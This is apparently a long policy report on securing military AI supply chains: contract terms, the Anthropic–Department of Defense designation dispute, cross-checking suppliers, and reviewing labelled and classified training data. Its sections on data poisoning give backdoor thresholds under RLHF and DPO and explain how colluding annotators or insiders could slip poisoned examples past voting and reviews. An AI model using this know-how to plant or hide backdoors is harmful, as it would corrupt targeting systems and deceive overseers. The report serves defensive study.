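The regulation also covers organisational conflicts of interest, aiming to prevent both unfair competitive advantages and roles that could bias a contractor's judgement. An agency may not pay a contractor to evaluate its own bid, or a competitor's, without safeguards for objectivity. This rule would apply if the department hired an AI company to judge a rival's bid.

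These protections don't cover all AI development. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, noted in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) that agencies sometimes develop advanced AI through agreements outside the regulation. A programme office using such an agreement would probably have to write equivalent conflict-of-interest rules into it. The government is also rewriting the regulation, following a presidential order of April 2025.

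GAO examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including four purchases by the Department of Defense. They covered 44 contracts and agreements. None of the agencies systematically collected lessons from these purchases, and officials said their policies did not require it. As a result, a contracting officer who has worked out good terms on data rights or testing has no regular way to pass them on. All four agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to collect lessons systematically. The sample was too small to represent all federal purchases.

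Data rights affect what an approver may look at. The government usually obtains a licence to use a contractor's intellectual property, and it may obtain broader rights to data if it paid for some or all of the development. Companies build their commercial base models mostly with private money, so the department has little claim to see that training data. It has a much better claim to a fine-tuning set that it paid for, but it should settle the matter in the contract. Useful terms would include:

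- a copy of the fine-tuning set, with the source of each example
- the names of the people who approved each change
- notice before the company replaces a model
- permission for a third party to test the model.

Recent policy may make such terms harder to get. Executive orders in 2025 told agencies to buy commercial products as far as possible, and a company selling a standard product has less reason to accept special terms.

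### The quarrel over a supplier's veto

Anthropic and the department disagreed about limits on how the military could use a model, not about changes to the model. The department treated those limits as giving the company a veto over military use. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) compares the dispute with earlier tensions over Project Maven, the department's image-analysis programme.

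The two sides began negotiating in the autumn of 2025, while discussing Claude's place on GenAI.mil. The department wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight autonomously, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address.

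In February 2026 the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The department objected to a company making these decisions. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Anthropic that the department had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it. Michael wrote in a memo of 2 March that the company wanted an "operational veto". He later explained that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits.

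A phone call like that would be a poor second key, because a commander might have only minutes to act, and the person answering would know little about the operation and would not be accountable to voters. If Michael's account is accurate, the department had good reason to refuse.

The standing limits gave Anthropic much less power than that. The California court found that the limits were purely contractual and that the company had no technical means of enforcing them.

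There is still a case for outside limits, because a head of state who wanted to turn AI on citizens could replace objecting officials more easily than a private company's managers. However, Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier's control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in operations. According to MeriTalk, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". An executive who can veto a use is also an insider with power over the armed forces. Legislators could instead set the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, so that neither a company nor the department decides them.

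### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, the department would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms linked to foreign adversaries, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without its limits on use. On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred military contractors from commercial dealings with the company, and on 3 March he designated it a risk under two separate laws.

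The department failed to separate duties in doing so. Its regulations for one of those laws require the under secretary for intelligence to write the risk assessment, but Michael wrote it while he was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. On 4 March he emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here." He said that his office had taken over AI risk assessments after a reorganisation, but the California court ruled that the department had broken its regulations.

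That court decided the case on 27 August, when Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it. She also ruled that the designation did not fit the law, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

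On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers the risk that "any person" may interfere with a system. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority thought the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain operations, even if the company had no access after deployment. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, reports that the dissenting judge thought the act required malicious intent.

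The two courts read similar facts differently. The appeals court relied on refusals at one agency and on evidence that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms of use. According to the California court, an unnamed executive asked about an operation, and Amodei then confirmed that the company had no objection.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing that month. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it.

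If the September ruling stands, it could affect every company that trains its own models, since each decides what its models refuse. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the department could use the act against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs.

Joint approval of model versions would reduce the risk that worried the majority. The department already tests each new version of a model, and it could also require the supplier to list changes to the model's refusals and obedience before an official signs. Nobody at the company could then impose a new refusal without the department's knowledge. Judge Lin found no evidence that the department had considered milder measures of this sort, while the appeals court accepted that none was reasonably available.

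### Moving away from Claude

On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Michael said on 10 September that about 90 per cent of the work on classified systems had moved off them, including everything on Palantir's Maven (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he told CNBC on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" or for its supply chain, which did not rule out other uses.

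Replacing a supplier can change a model's disposition more than any batch of 300 examples, because another developer's choices about obedience and refusal replace the old developer's. A force should therefore treat the replacement as a tier 1 change. Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. Preference and speed are sensible things to ask users about, but they don't show whether the new models rank an ambulance correctly.

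### Several suppliers as a cross-check

Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake because the leading company changes so often. Buying from several suppliers could also help catch tampering. Two models from different companies would rank the same vehicles, and an officer would review any large disagreement. If only one model ranked every vehicle with the painted marking last, the officer would see the effect of the engineer's tampering without anyone having to inspect the weights.

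The extra work can be small. If the models rank 1,000 objects a day and disagree seriously about 3 per cent of them, an officer who spends five minutes on each of those 30 cases needs two and a half hours. If they disagreed about 30 per cent, the checks would take 25 hours of work each day, and officers would probably start ignoring the disagreements.

The check works only if the same insider has not influenced both models. If the contractor fine-tuned both on the same 20,000 examples, both would learn to ignore the marking. Poisoned text on the public internet could also reach both companies' base models. An integrator such as Palantir, which connects models to military data, might send both the same corrupted system prompt. A force could avoid shared examples by not fine-tuning one of the models, but that model would be less accurate and its outputs would differ from the other model's more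 often.

When a platform offers several models as alternatives, as GenAI.mil does, a user whose request is refused by one model can try another, and so can get whatever the most compliant model will provide. For the models to serve as a cross-check on a sensitive request, such as one for a list of targets, the software would have to require two of them to agree or send the disagreement to a person.

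Using several suppliers would also make it easier to act on a suspicion. Removing Claude took the department more than six months. A force that already had a second tested model in service could suspend the first on the day somebody found the 300 examples.

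## Who checks the people who label the data?

An engineer slipped in the 300 examples about the painted marking, but annotators produce most of a fine-tuning set. They decide what the model learns from each example, so a dishonest annotator can influence it without touching the training code or the weights.

### What annotators do

For models that interpret images, annotators draw a box around each object and name it. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2024) described a task on Toloka, a platform for gig workers, to draw boxes around human bodies in a security-camera still of a girls' dance class. A military annotator does the same with vehicles in drone footage. If annotators consistently label a type of ambulance as an armoured car, the model will learn to make the same mistake.

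For language models, annotators write example answers and compare a model's answers. In *WebGPT* (2021), a study of a model that answers questions by searching the web, each example took a contractor about 15 minutes and each comparison about 10.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), comparisons affect a model indirectly, as Rando and Tramèr (2023) explain in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The reward model then scores the main model's new answers during reinforcement learning. The annotators never see these answers, but their preferences influence all of them. If they favour answers that carry out a commander's doubtful order over answers that question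 it, the model may become more obedient in situations that no annotator considered. A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the main model on the choices themselves, without a reward model.

### Who labels military data

Project Maven relied on gig workers to label images in its early days. The Intercept (2019) reported that in October 2017 Google, then a Maven contractor, sent satellite images and labelling instructions to CrowdFlower, later renamed Figure Eight. CrowdFlower's workers marked buildings, trees and other objects. An account executive at the company confirmed its role and said the workers did not know they were working for Google or the military. The platform had many users in Venezuela, Indonesia and Russia as well as the United States, but The Intercept did not establish where the people who labelled Maven's images lived.

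Appen, an Australian company that recruits gig workers worldwide, held US military contracts worth $17 million between 2005 and 2020, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026). The contracts were for language data, and two of them mentioned Somali. One former worker transcribed Somali recordings in a Kenyan refugee camp without knowing who they were for. The reporters could not determine whether his tasks were for the military.

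In *Done Data Work?*, Kauffman (2026) recalls marking "border crossings" on pictures of a desert for 25 to 65 cents per set of 10 to 15 images. She stopped because she suspected somebody would use the labels to catch people. She then found that the client belonged to Maxar Intelligence, which had contracts with the Department of Defense and the Department of Homeland Security. She wants platforms to let workers opt out of weapons and surveillance projects.

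Hiding the purpose of the work from labellers gives a military some protection, because people who don't know an image is military are less likely to mislabel it on purpose. But they also can't tell which mistakes matter, and the Air Force requires the second person in two-person control to be able to recognise a wrong act. The protection is also weak, since Kauffman guessed the likely purpose from the images alone.

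The government now has a contractor that specialises in sensitive labelling. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, took over Maven in 2022. NGA (2024) invited bids for a programme called Sequoia, worth up to $708 million over as many as seven years, which it called its largest labelling effort to date. Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025) reported that Enabled Intelligence, a company founded in 2020 to label sensitive and classified data, won the contract. One of its partners is Vantor, formerly Maxar Intelligence. By October 2026 Enabled Intelligence had 150 employees in Virginia, according to Newsroom America. It can probably vet them far more closely than a gig platform vets its users.

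Sequoia does not cover the commercial base models that the department also buys. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) cites a Dutch investigation that found at least 30 data-work platforms serving Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. These platforms often hide the client's name, and workers often have to sign non-disclosure agreements. A military customer would struggle to learn whose preferences had shaped a base model.

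### How many corrupted rankings it takes

Rando and Tramèr simulated a dishonest annotator who favoured harmful answers under a particular condition. Corrupting 0.5 per cent of the rankings cut the reward model's accuracy under that condition from 75 to 44 per cent. Carrying the behaviour through to the finished model was harder and required corrupting about 5 per cent of the rankings.

The share of the data an attacker must poison depends heavily on the training method. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) report that planting a backdoor takes at least 4 per cent with the kind of RLHF that Rando and Tramèr used, but that 0.5 per cent was enough with DPO. A contractor that switched to DPO to simplify its training might therefore need much stricter control of its annotators.

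Models also differ in how much corrupt preference data affects them. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) altered 3 to 5 per cent of the preference data for 22 models. Some hardly changed, while others adopted the planted behaviour most of the time. Larger models were not reliably safer. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes two models trained on data in which 10 per cent of the pairs were corrupt. Both learned to prefer the bad answer in nearly all of those pairs, but the preference carried over only partly to their answers to new prompts.

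Adding honest data does little to counter corrupt examples, as the 250-document experiments showed, but it may help against corrupt rankings. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis by Nika and colleagues in which the number of corrupt rankings an attacker must add grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. If that holds in practice, a contractor with few reviewers should have them check the example answers before the rankings.

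### Three votes as a two-person rule

A contractor can apply a form of two-person control to labelling by having several people label the same item. Suppose 5 per cent of a large pool of annotators are corrupt and always give the same wrong answer, while the honest ones never make mistakes. For each item, software picks three people at random and uses the majority's answer.

The corrupt side wins when exactly two of the three are corrupt, which happens in 3 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.7125 per cent, of cases. It also wins when all three are corrupt, which happens in another 0.0125 per cent. The total is 0.725 per cent, or 725 items in 100,000. The table compares this with other rules under the same assumptions.

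| Rule | Labels needed for 100,000 items | Corrupt labels accepted | Items sent to an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 100,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Majority of three | 300,000 | 725 | 0 |
| Majority of five | 500,000 | 116 | 0 |
| Two must agree | 200,000 | 250 | 9,500 |
| Three must agree | 300,000 | 12 or 13 | 14,250 |

Voting removes most of the corrupt labels, but the 725 that remain may still be too many. That is nearly three times the 250 documents that can plant a backdoor. The remaining share, 0.725 per cent, is above the 0.5 per cent that was enough under DPO but well below the 4 or 5 per cent needed for RLHF with a reward model.

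The corrupt annotators would also have little control over which 725 labels they changed. If vehicles with the painted marking appeared in 2,000 of the 100,000 images, they would win the vote on only about 15 of those, and the other 1,985 labels would be correct. This protection depends on assigning images to annotators at random. On a platform where workers choose their own tasks, two cooperating annotators could both pick the images of marked vehicles and outvote the third every time.

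Majority voting is weaker than the nuclear rule, under which either member of a team can stop the work. Two corrupt annotators can outvote an honest one. If two people must agree instead, either can block a label, and in the table this lets through about a third as many corrupt labels with fewer annotators. A contractor that prefers majority voting should at least keep a record of the losing votes, because an honest annotator would have objected to all but 12 or 13 of the 725 corrupt labels that pass.

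Honest people disagree as well, especially about rankings. The contractors in WebGPT agreed with one another on 73 per cent of comparisons, so a rule requiring two labellers to agree would send about 27,000 of every 100,000 comparisons to an expert. The rule is more practical when labellers are naming vehicles. Developers often find even majority voting too slow. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent, but the researchers usually collected only one label per comparison so they could cover more comparisons.

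### When the voters share an employer

The arithmetic assumes that the three votes are independent. Suppose 50 of the pool's 1,000 annotators are corrupt, and all 50 work for one subcontractor with a staff of 100. The pool is still 5 per cent corrupt. But if that subcontractor labels a batch of 100,000 items by itself, half of its staff are corrupt, so corrupt annotators win the vote on about 50,000 items.

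A subcontractor can also produce corrupt labels when all its annotators are honest. A supervisor could write in the instructions that any vehicle with a certain marking is civilian. Three annotators following that rule would agree with each other, although the supervisor had in effect labelled every marked vehicle. Labelling instructions should therefore need a second approver, as changes to target classes do.

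Sequoia is a single-award contract, so one company is responsible for the labels even though it has partners. NGA could check the labels without a conflict of interest by paying an unconnected firm to relabel a random sample. NGA posted the full request for proposals on a classified site, so the public cannot see whether the contract already provides for this.

Somebody could also change the labels after the vote. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes how a platform that handles preference data could reverse the rankings on a chosen topic before training.

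### Catching a dishonest annotator

Known-answer items are tasks that a trusted person has already done, which a contractor mixes in with its annotators' ordinary work. The WebGPT researchers did about 100 comparisons themselves and gave them to every annotator. The annotators matched the researchers' answers 74 per cent of the time. With that much honest disagreement, an annotator who lied occasionally would not stand out. The method works better for labelling vehicles, where there is usually a right answer.

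If the painted marking appears on one vehicle in a thousand, a random set of 100 known-answer items has a 90 per cent chance of not including it. Somebody who knows which labels are sensitive therefore has to pick the items deliberately and keep them secret. Giving everyone the same items, as in WebGPT, makes it easier for annotators to warn each other about them.

Agreement statistics compare annotators with each other, but raw agreement can mislead. Two people who each labelled 95 per cent of vehicles as trucks without looking would agree about 90 per cent of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance and dividing by the maximum possible improvement over chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, two annotators agreed on 78.3 per cent of 23 pairs,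 but their kappa was 0.66.

These statistics are good at catching careless annotators but poor at catching conspirators, who agree with each other. The summarisation researchers agreed with each other on 65 to 80 per cent of comparisons, depending on difficulty, and on about 95 per cent of those they had discussed. A contractor should therefore investigate any two annotators who agree unusually often, since they may be talking to each other.

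Contractors also screen annotators before hiring them. In *VeriTrail* (2025), candidates had to label 42 claims as a test, and WebGPT's annotators completed a paid trial lasting a few hours. These tests measure skill, so a military force would need security vetting to judge honesty. Some platforms also monitor annotators while they work. Workers on Scale AI's Outlier platform told reporters that software tracked their activity and took screenshots, according to Eastern Eye's *Meta-linked Scale AI faces scrutiny over data scraping by gig workers*. A source said the purpose was to pay people accurately. Screenshots can show that a worker opened an image, but not whether they believed the label they gave it.

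Contractors can separate duties without buying extra labels. In the dataset that Rando and Tramèr used, the same annotator wrote each prompt and ranked the answers, and their simulated attack relied on one person doing both. They suggest giving the two jobs to different people.

The contractor should also record who made each label, when, under which version of the instructions, and who has changed it since. Fu and colleagues note that developers usually lack the full history of their preference data. With that history, a contractor that caught one dishonest annotator could have others redo all of that person's work. The record would also have exposed the engineer's 300 examples, because it would have listed no annotator as their source. A fingerprint of the finished labels, stored away from the platform, would reveal any later reversal.

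### What the checks cost

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), 1,200 labels from crowd workers cost $572, or about 48 cents each. At that price, labelling 100,000 items once would cost $48,000, and labelling them three times would cost $143,000. The researchers also spent significant time reviewing the work and sending back rejected items over about five rounds.

If each comparison takes 10 minutes, getting three opinions on each of 100,000 comparisons would take 50,000 hours, or a year's work for 25 people. Sequoia could pay for that, but people with the right clearances and knowledge are probably scarcer than money. A contractor could save these people's time by using several annotators only for labels that affect target classes, obedience or refusals, and checking random samples of the rest.

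### When models do the labelling

Labelling by AI is much cheaper than labelling by people. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025) put the cost of labelling a dataset with OpenAI's GPT-4o at $535, against a rough estimate of $3,000 for a comparable human-labelled dataset. Military contractors are adopting AI labelling. In August 2026 Enabled Intelligence took on the AI company Seekr as a subcontractor to build agents that speed up labelling and quality checks, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Enabled Intelligence, Seekr Expand AI Data Labeling for NGA*. The companies say they will maintain Enabled Intelligence's 95 per cent accuracy standard.

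A 95% accuracy standard would allow 5,000 wrong labels in 100,000. Errors spread across many kinds of vehicle might do little harm, but the same number concentrated on one marking could teach the model to ignore it. Three copies of one model count as a single voter, because they usually make the same mistakes. Whoever writes the labelling prompt can change every label at once, so the prompt needs a second approver. The agents that check labels should run on a different model from the agents that produce them, under different staff.

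People can still check a sample. The RideWay researchers had people judge 75 randomly chosen results without seeing the AI judges' verdicts, and they disagreed with the AI on seven. A sample of 75 would have a 58 per cent chance of missing all 725 corrupt labels in the earlier example, while a sample of 412 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. But at 95 per cent accuracy, those 412 would also contain about 20 ordinary mistakes, and a reviewer might not notice that three of the wrong labels had something in common. Checking every label on the 2,000 marked vehicles would be more effective, and would take one person about 67 hours at two minutes each.

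Ordinary users also act as annotators when a developer trains a model on their votes. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that one user with no special access could change a model's behaviour for everybody through prompts and up or down votes, if the developer trained the model on that feedback. A supplier that trained on votes from a military chat platform would be using labels from people it had never screened as annotators, and no second person would review those labels. The department's contracts should forbid this unless the votes go through the same checks as other training data.

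## Can classified training data be independently reviewed?

A good reviewer of training data knows the subject and gains nothing by approving the data. If the data is classified, the reviewer also needs permission to read it, and most people with permission work on the project. Independent reviewers are therefore hard to find, and the shortage will get worse if the Department of Defense starts training models on classified data.

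In the United States, seeing classified information requires both a security clearance and a reason connected with one's official duties, known as a need to know. The government puts some of its most sensitive information into compartments, each with its own list of approved readers, and runs some projects as special access programmes under even stricter rules. An officer with a Top Secret clearance may therefore have no access to a particular compartment or programme.

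These rules don't forbid review. Checking training data is an official duty, so a reviewer can have a need to know. But somebody has to confirm that need, and in a closely held programme that may be the manager whose data the reviewer wants to check.

### The plan to train on secrets

When the department's plan to train models on classified documents became public in March 2026, military users already had commercial models that could read such documents. According to The Decoder, those models answered questions about the documents without learning from them. When a model only reads a document, software can first check whether the user may see it. Training instead spreads the document's contents across the weights, which are the same for everyone who uses the model.

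The training would take place in accredited data centres, where company staff would rarely see the data. Before using any classified data, the US Defense Department would test how well models performed with unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images. The Decoder's article and Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* both draw on one MIT Technology Review report, which cited a US defence official, so they count as a single source.

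According to Engadget, Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned that a model shared by the whole department could reveal secrets to staff who were not cleared for them. He was not worried that the secrets would reach the public, because the models would be for military use only.

A model trained on secrets might repeat some of them in its answers. Training a separate model for each group of cleared users would limit who could see them, but it would make review harder. Ten compartments would need ten fine-tuning sets and ten rounds of testing, and each compartment would have few possible reviewers. The testers would need clearances too, because they might see secrets in the model's answers.

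Since March, the department has announced much more about using models on secret networks than about training them there. The agreements with AI companies it announced on 1 May are for deploying their technology on those networks, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (2026). The models on GenAI.mil that Vincent described in September as military-tuned are for unclassified work. No public report up to late November 2026 seems to describe classified training under way, though the department could start without announcing it.

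### Thirty cleared people

Suppose a special access programme has 30 cleared people, and 20 of them built its training pipeline. Of the other ten, three manage the programme and three handle its security and accounts, so four might be able to judge training data. If two of those four supplied the examples, the programme has two independent reviewers.

Picking reviewers at random would not help much. When a builder makes a change, 19 of the other 29 people are also builders, so about two-thirds of the time the reviewer would be a colleague who had worked on the same system. If the programme used only its two independent reviewers, every engineer would know who would read the next batch, which would make collusion easier.

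The engineer who added 300 examples about a painted marking would have a good chance of succeeding here, because the analyst who knows whose marking it is might not be among the 30 people.

Adding four outside reviewers would raise the number of independent reviewers from two to six, while increasing the number of people who know the secret by 13 per cent. That seems a good trade for a programme whose data could change what a weapon attacks. A manager who answers for leaks may disagree, since a leak could end their career and a corrupted example might never be discovered.

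### When the pipeline has compartments too

A developer can also divide knowledge of its safeguards. Banerjee and Aarne suggest separating the teams that work on different stages of data filtering. One team might detect spam while another looks for steganography (messages hidden inside innocent-looking material). An insider on one team would not know how the other filters worked, so they would find it harder to write examples that passed them all. The rule that bars people with Sigma 14 knowledge from handling warheads rests on similar reasoning.

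Banerjee and Aarne concede that dividing knowledge of the data filters among teams slows the work, may produce worse filters, and concentrates power in the few researchers who know the whole pipeline. Suppose 12 engineers all understand every filter. Any of them could design data to evade the filters, but the other 11 could recognise it. If the developer splits them into four teams and only two leaders see everything, only those two could design such data, but if one of them did, only the other could recognise it.

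The developer could reduce this risk by barring both leaders from adding training data and having somebody outside the teams review their changes to the filters. In a special access programme, that reviewer would again have to be one of the very few people with access.

### Five ways to widen the pool

The table compares five ways to independently check secret data. The entries are judgements about how each would work in a programme like the one with 30 people.

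| Way out | What the reviewer sees | New people who learn the secrets | Could it start now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing cleared review cell | All the data | A few for each programme | Yes, if the department creates the posts |
| Reviewers from another agency | All the data | A few, under a different chief | Yes, but each needs access |
| Summaries and statistics | Counts, sources and edited examples | Few or none | Yes |
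| Trial on unclassified data | Everything in the trial, nothing in the real set | None | The department has proposed one, to measure performance |
| Proofs about hidden data | A verified answer to a fixed question | None | Only for simple questions |

#### A standing cell

A review cell is a permanent group whose only job is to check other people's training data. If ten programmes each had four outside reviewers of their own, the department would need 40 people. A cell of 12 could do the same work if each member covered three or four programmes. Reading 20,000 examples from each programme once a year, at two minutes each, would take about a third of the cell's time, leaving the rest for smaller batches.

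Each member of the review cell would know the secrets of several programmes, which would make the cell attractive to foreign intelligence services. John Walker did great damage by selling the cipher keys of one navy to the Soviet Union. The department could limit the risk by screening the cell's members as strictly as people who handle nuclear weapons and by rotating them between programmes, though each rotation would add to what a member knew.

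The cell would need guaranteed access to every programme. If managers could decide case by case whether reviewers had a need to know, they could exclude those they found inconvenient. A standing rule could reserve four places on each programme's access list for the cell, and the cell's chief would fill them.

Reviewers might understand training data and still not recognise a marking on a vehicle. They could ask an analyst elsewhere who knows the enemy's vehicles. The analyst can say whose marking it is without learning that it came from a training set, as long as the marking itself is not secret.

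Recruiting the cell from outside government would be slow. The Federation of American Scientists' *Shared Classified Commercial Coworking Spaces* explains that organisations without classified facilities see building them as a risky investment with an unknown return. Contracting officers in a hurry often choose suppliers that already have access. A university group skilled at finding corrupted data would face the same barrier. But the firms that already have secure rooms are more likely to be selling the department other things.

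#### Another agency

Reviewers from another agency do not depend on the programme's manager for promotion. The nearest existing arrangement to such a review comes from Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It gave federal agencies until 1 August to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, that process also sets the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists a voluntary framework for giving the government access to such models before release. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits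 on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still described the testing as voluntary and run by the National Security Agency.

This process would not have caught the 300 examples, because it measures how good a finished model is at cyber operations. The order does show that a security agency can be assigned to examine other organisations' models.

The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, so it could not be relied on to resist the defence secretary. It would probably be independent enough to review an Air Force programme, judging by the Air Force's own standard for nuclear software, which lets analysts and developers share a superior only at a very senior level. Reviewers from the Department of Energy, which already clears people for nuclear secrets, would be outside the secretary's authority but would still answer to the president. Only people outside the executive branch, such as legislators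 with access to the secrets, could check a president.

#### Summaries, and data that need not be secret

A programme could let outsiders see statistics about its data without showing them the data, but what they could find would depend on which statistics they saw. Suppose the fine-tuning set ranks each of 20 vehicle types 1,000 times in lists of ten, and each type's average position is fifth. If the engineer's 300 marked vehicles are spread evenly across the types, each type gets 15 extra last places and its average moves from 5 to about 5.07, which nobody would notice. But a table sorted by marking would show that one symbol came last all 300 times it appeared.

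If the engineers who build a model also summarise its training data, they decide how to sort it, so outside reviewers should choose the categories. The reviewers could write the questions, and software inside the secure facility could return only counts. But enough narrow questions can reveal the data. For example, counts of examples from one region in March, broken down by day and sensor, would show where satellites were looking. Someone therefore has to limit the questions, and those limits can also block the ones that would expose a dishonest engineer.

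Reviewers can also read examples with sensitive details removed. Intelligence agencies already write some reports with a "tear line", below which the text leaves out sensitive sources so that more people can read it. A training example without its date, place and sensor would still show the vehicle, the marking and the ranking, which is all an analyst would have needed to question the 300. Whoever edits the examples could also remove evidence, so a member of the review cell should compare a random sample with the originals.

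Some of the data may be overclassified. In a memo of 5 October 2026, the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, complained that outdated procedures led to incorrect classifications and were "trapping vital data in stovepipes", according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. An Air Force notice in August 2026 said hundreds of officials could classify information and frequently overclassified it. Feinberg ordered a limited trial of AI-aided classification tools within 180 days, by early April 2027.

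More accurate classification would let more people review training data. But if the trial succeeds, the tool will become the department's single reference for original classification decisions. Anyone who could alter it might then hide a data set from reviewers by raising its classification. Changes to the tool would therefore need a second approver, for the same reason that changes to the rule deciding what gets reviewed would.

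#### A trial without secrets

The department's proposed trial on unclassified data could test the pipeline's security as well as the model's performance. Outside experts could read the training code and try to get corrupted satellite images past the reviewers. Banerjee and Aarne recommend similar tests for commercial developers, in which intelligence agencies would test the security of the developers' systems and private firms would try to poison their models. The department could then fingerprint the approved code and use only that version in the classified centre.

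The trial could also compare two kinds of review, with one group looking at every image and another seeing only statistics. The department would count how many of the planted images each group found. If the statistics group missed most of them, the department would know not to rely on statistics for the secret data.

Outsiders who take part in a trial cannot check data that engineers add later. A dishonest engineer would behave well during the trial and add the 300 examples after the outsiders leave.

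#### Proving something about data nobody may see

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic technique that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A programme could first publish a fingerprint of its fine-tuning set, which fixes the contents without disclosing them. It could then prove to an outsider that every example in the set carries valid digital signatures from two people on an approved list, without revealing the examples.

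Such a proof would have caught the engineer if the 300 examples had only one signature, but not if a friendly colleague had also signed them. A proof can establish that a ranking is correct only if someone has first defined "correct" as a rule that a computer can check, and a programme that had such a rule for every vehicle would have little need to train a model.

Proofs about whole training runs are much less practical, because they take more computing than the training itself. Auditors could instead check records of every training step, but Banerjee and Aarne expect storing those records to be a serious problem. They also call for more research into how a data supplier could prove the integrity of its data to a buyer, including by cryptographic means.

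Secure hardware offers a cheaper substitute. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory and produce a signed record of which program ran. Outsiders could write a checking program, and the secure centre could run it on the classified data and send back a signed result. The outsiders would have to trust the manufacturer and the staff with physical access to the machine, and researchers have broken the security of several such designs. The program would also check only for patterns its writers had thought of.

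An outsider might learn something from the amount of computing alone. Help Net Security suggests that countries could monitor each other's military AI this way, because computing leaves a measurable footprint. Inside one department, an inspector could compare a centre's computing use with its approved runs without seeing any data. A large secret training run would stand out, but fine-tuning on a few hundred extra examples uses so little computing that it could go unnoticed among the day's ordinary work.

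## Should independent testers be able to block a release?

A tester can judge a model by giving it realistic work and recording what it does, without reading its training data. This is useful when the data is secret or too large to read. A tester whose exercise included a launcher with the painted marking would have seen the model rank it last, no matter how the 300 examples had got into the fine-tuning set.

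The Department of Defense's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation leads an office that oversees independent tests of weapons. The Director can delay a weapon's full production but cannot forbid it.

### What the testing law requires

The U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* defines operational testing as a field test, under realistic combat conditions, of whether a weapon is effective and suitable when typical military users operate it. Engineers have already checked the weapon against its technical specifications by then, but a gun can meet those and still be useless to a tired crew in the rain.

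Congress created the Director's post in 1983, after scandals such as the test failures of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The president appoints the Director with the Senate's consent and can remove them, but must give both houses of Congress the reasons.

For a major weapon programme, the U.S. Code's *Title 10* sets out these steps:

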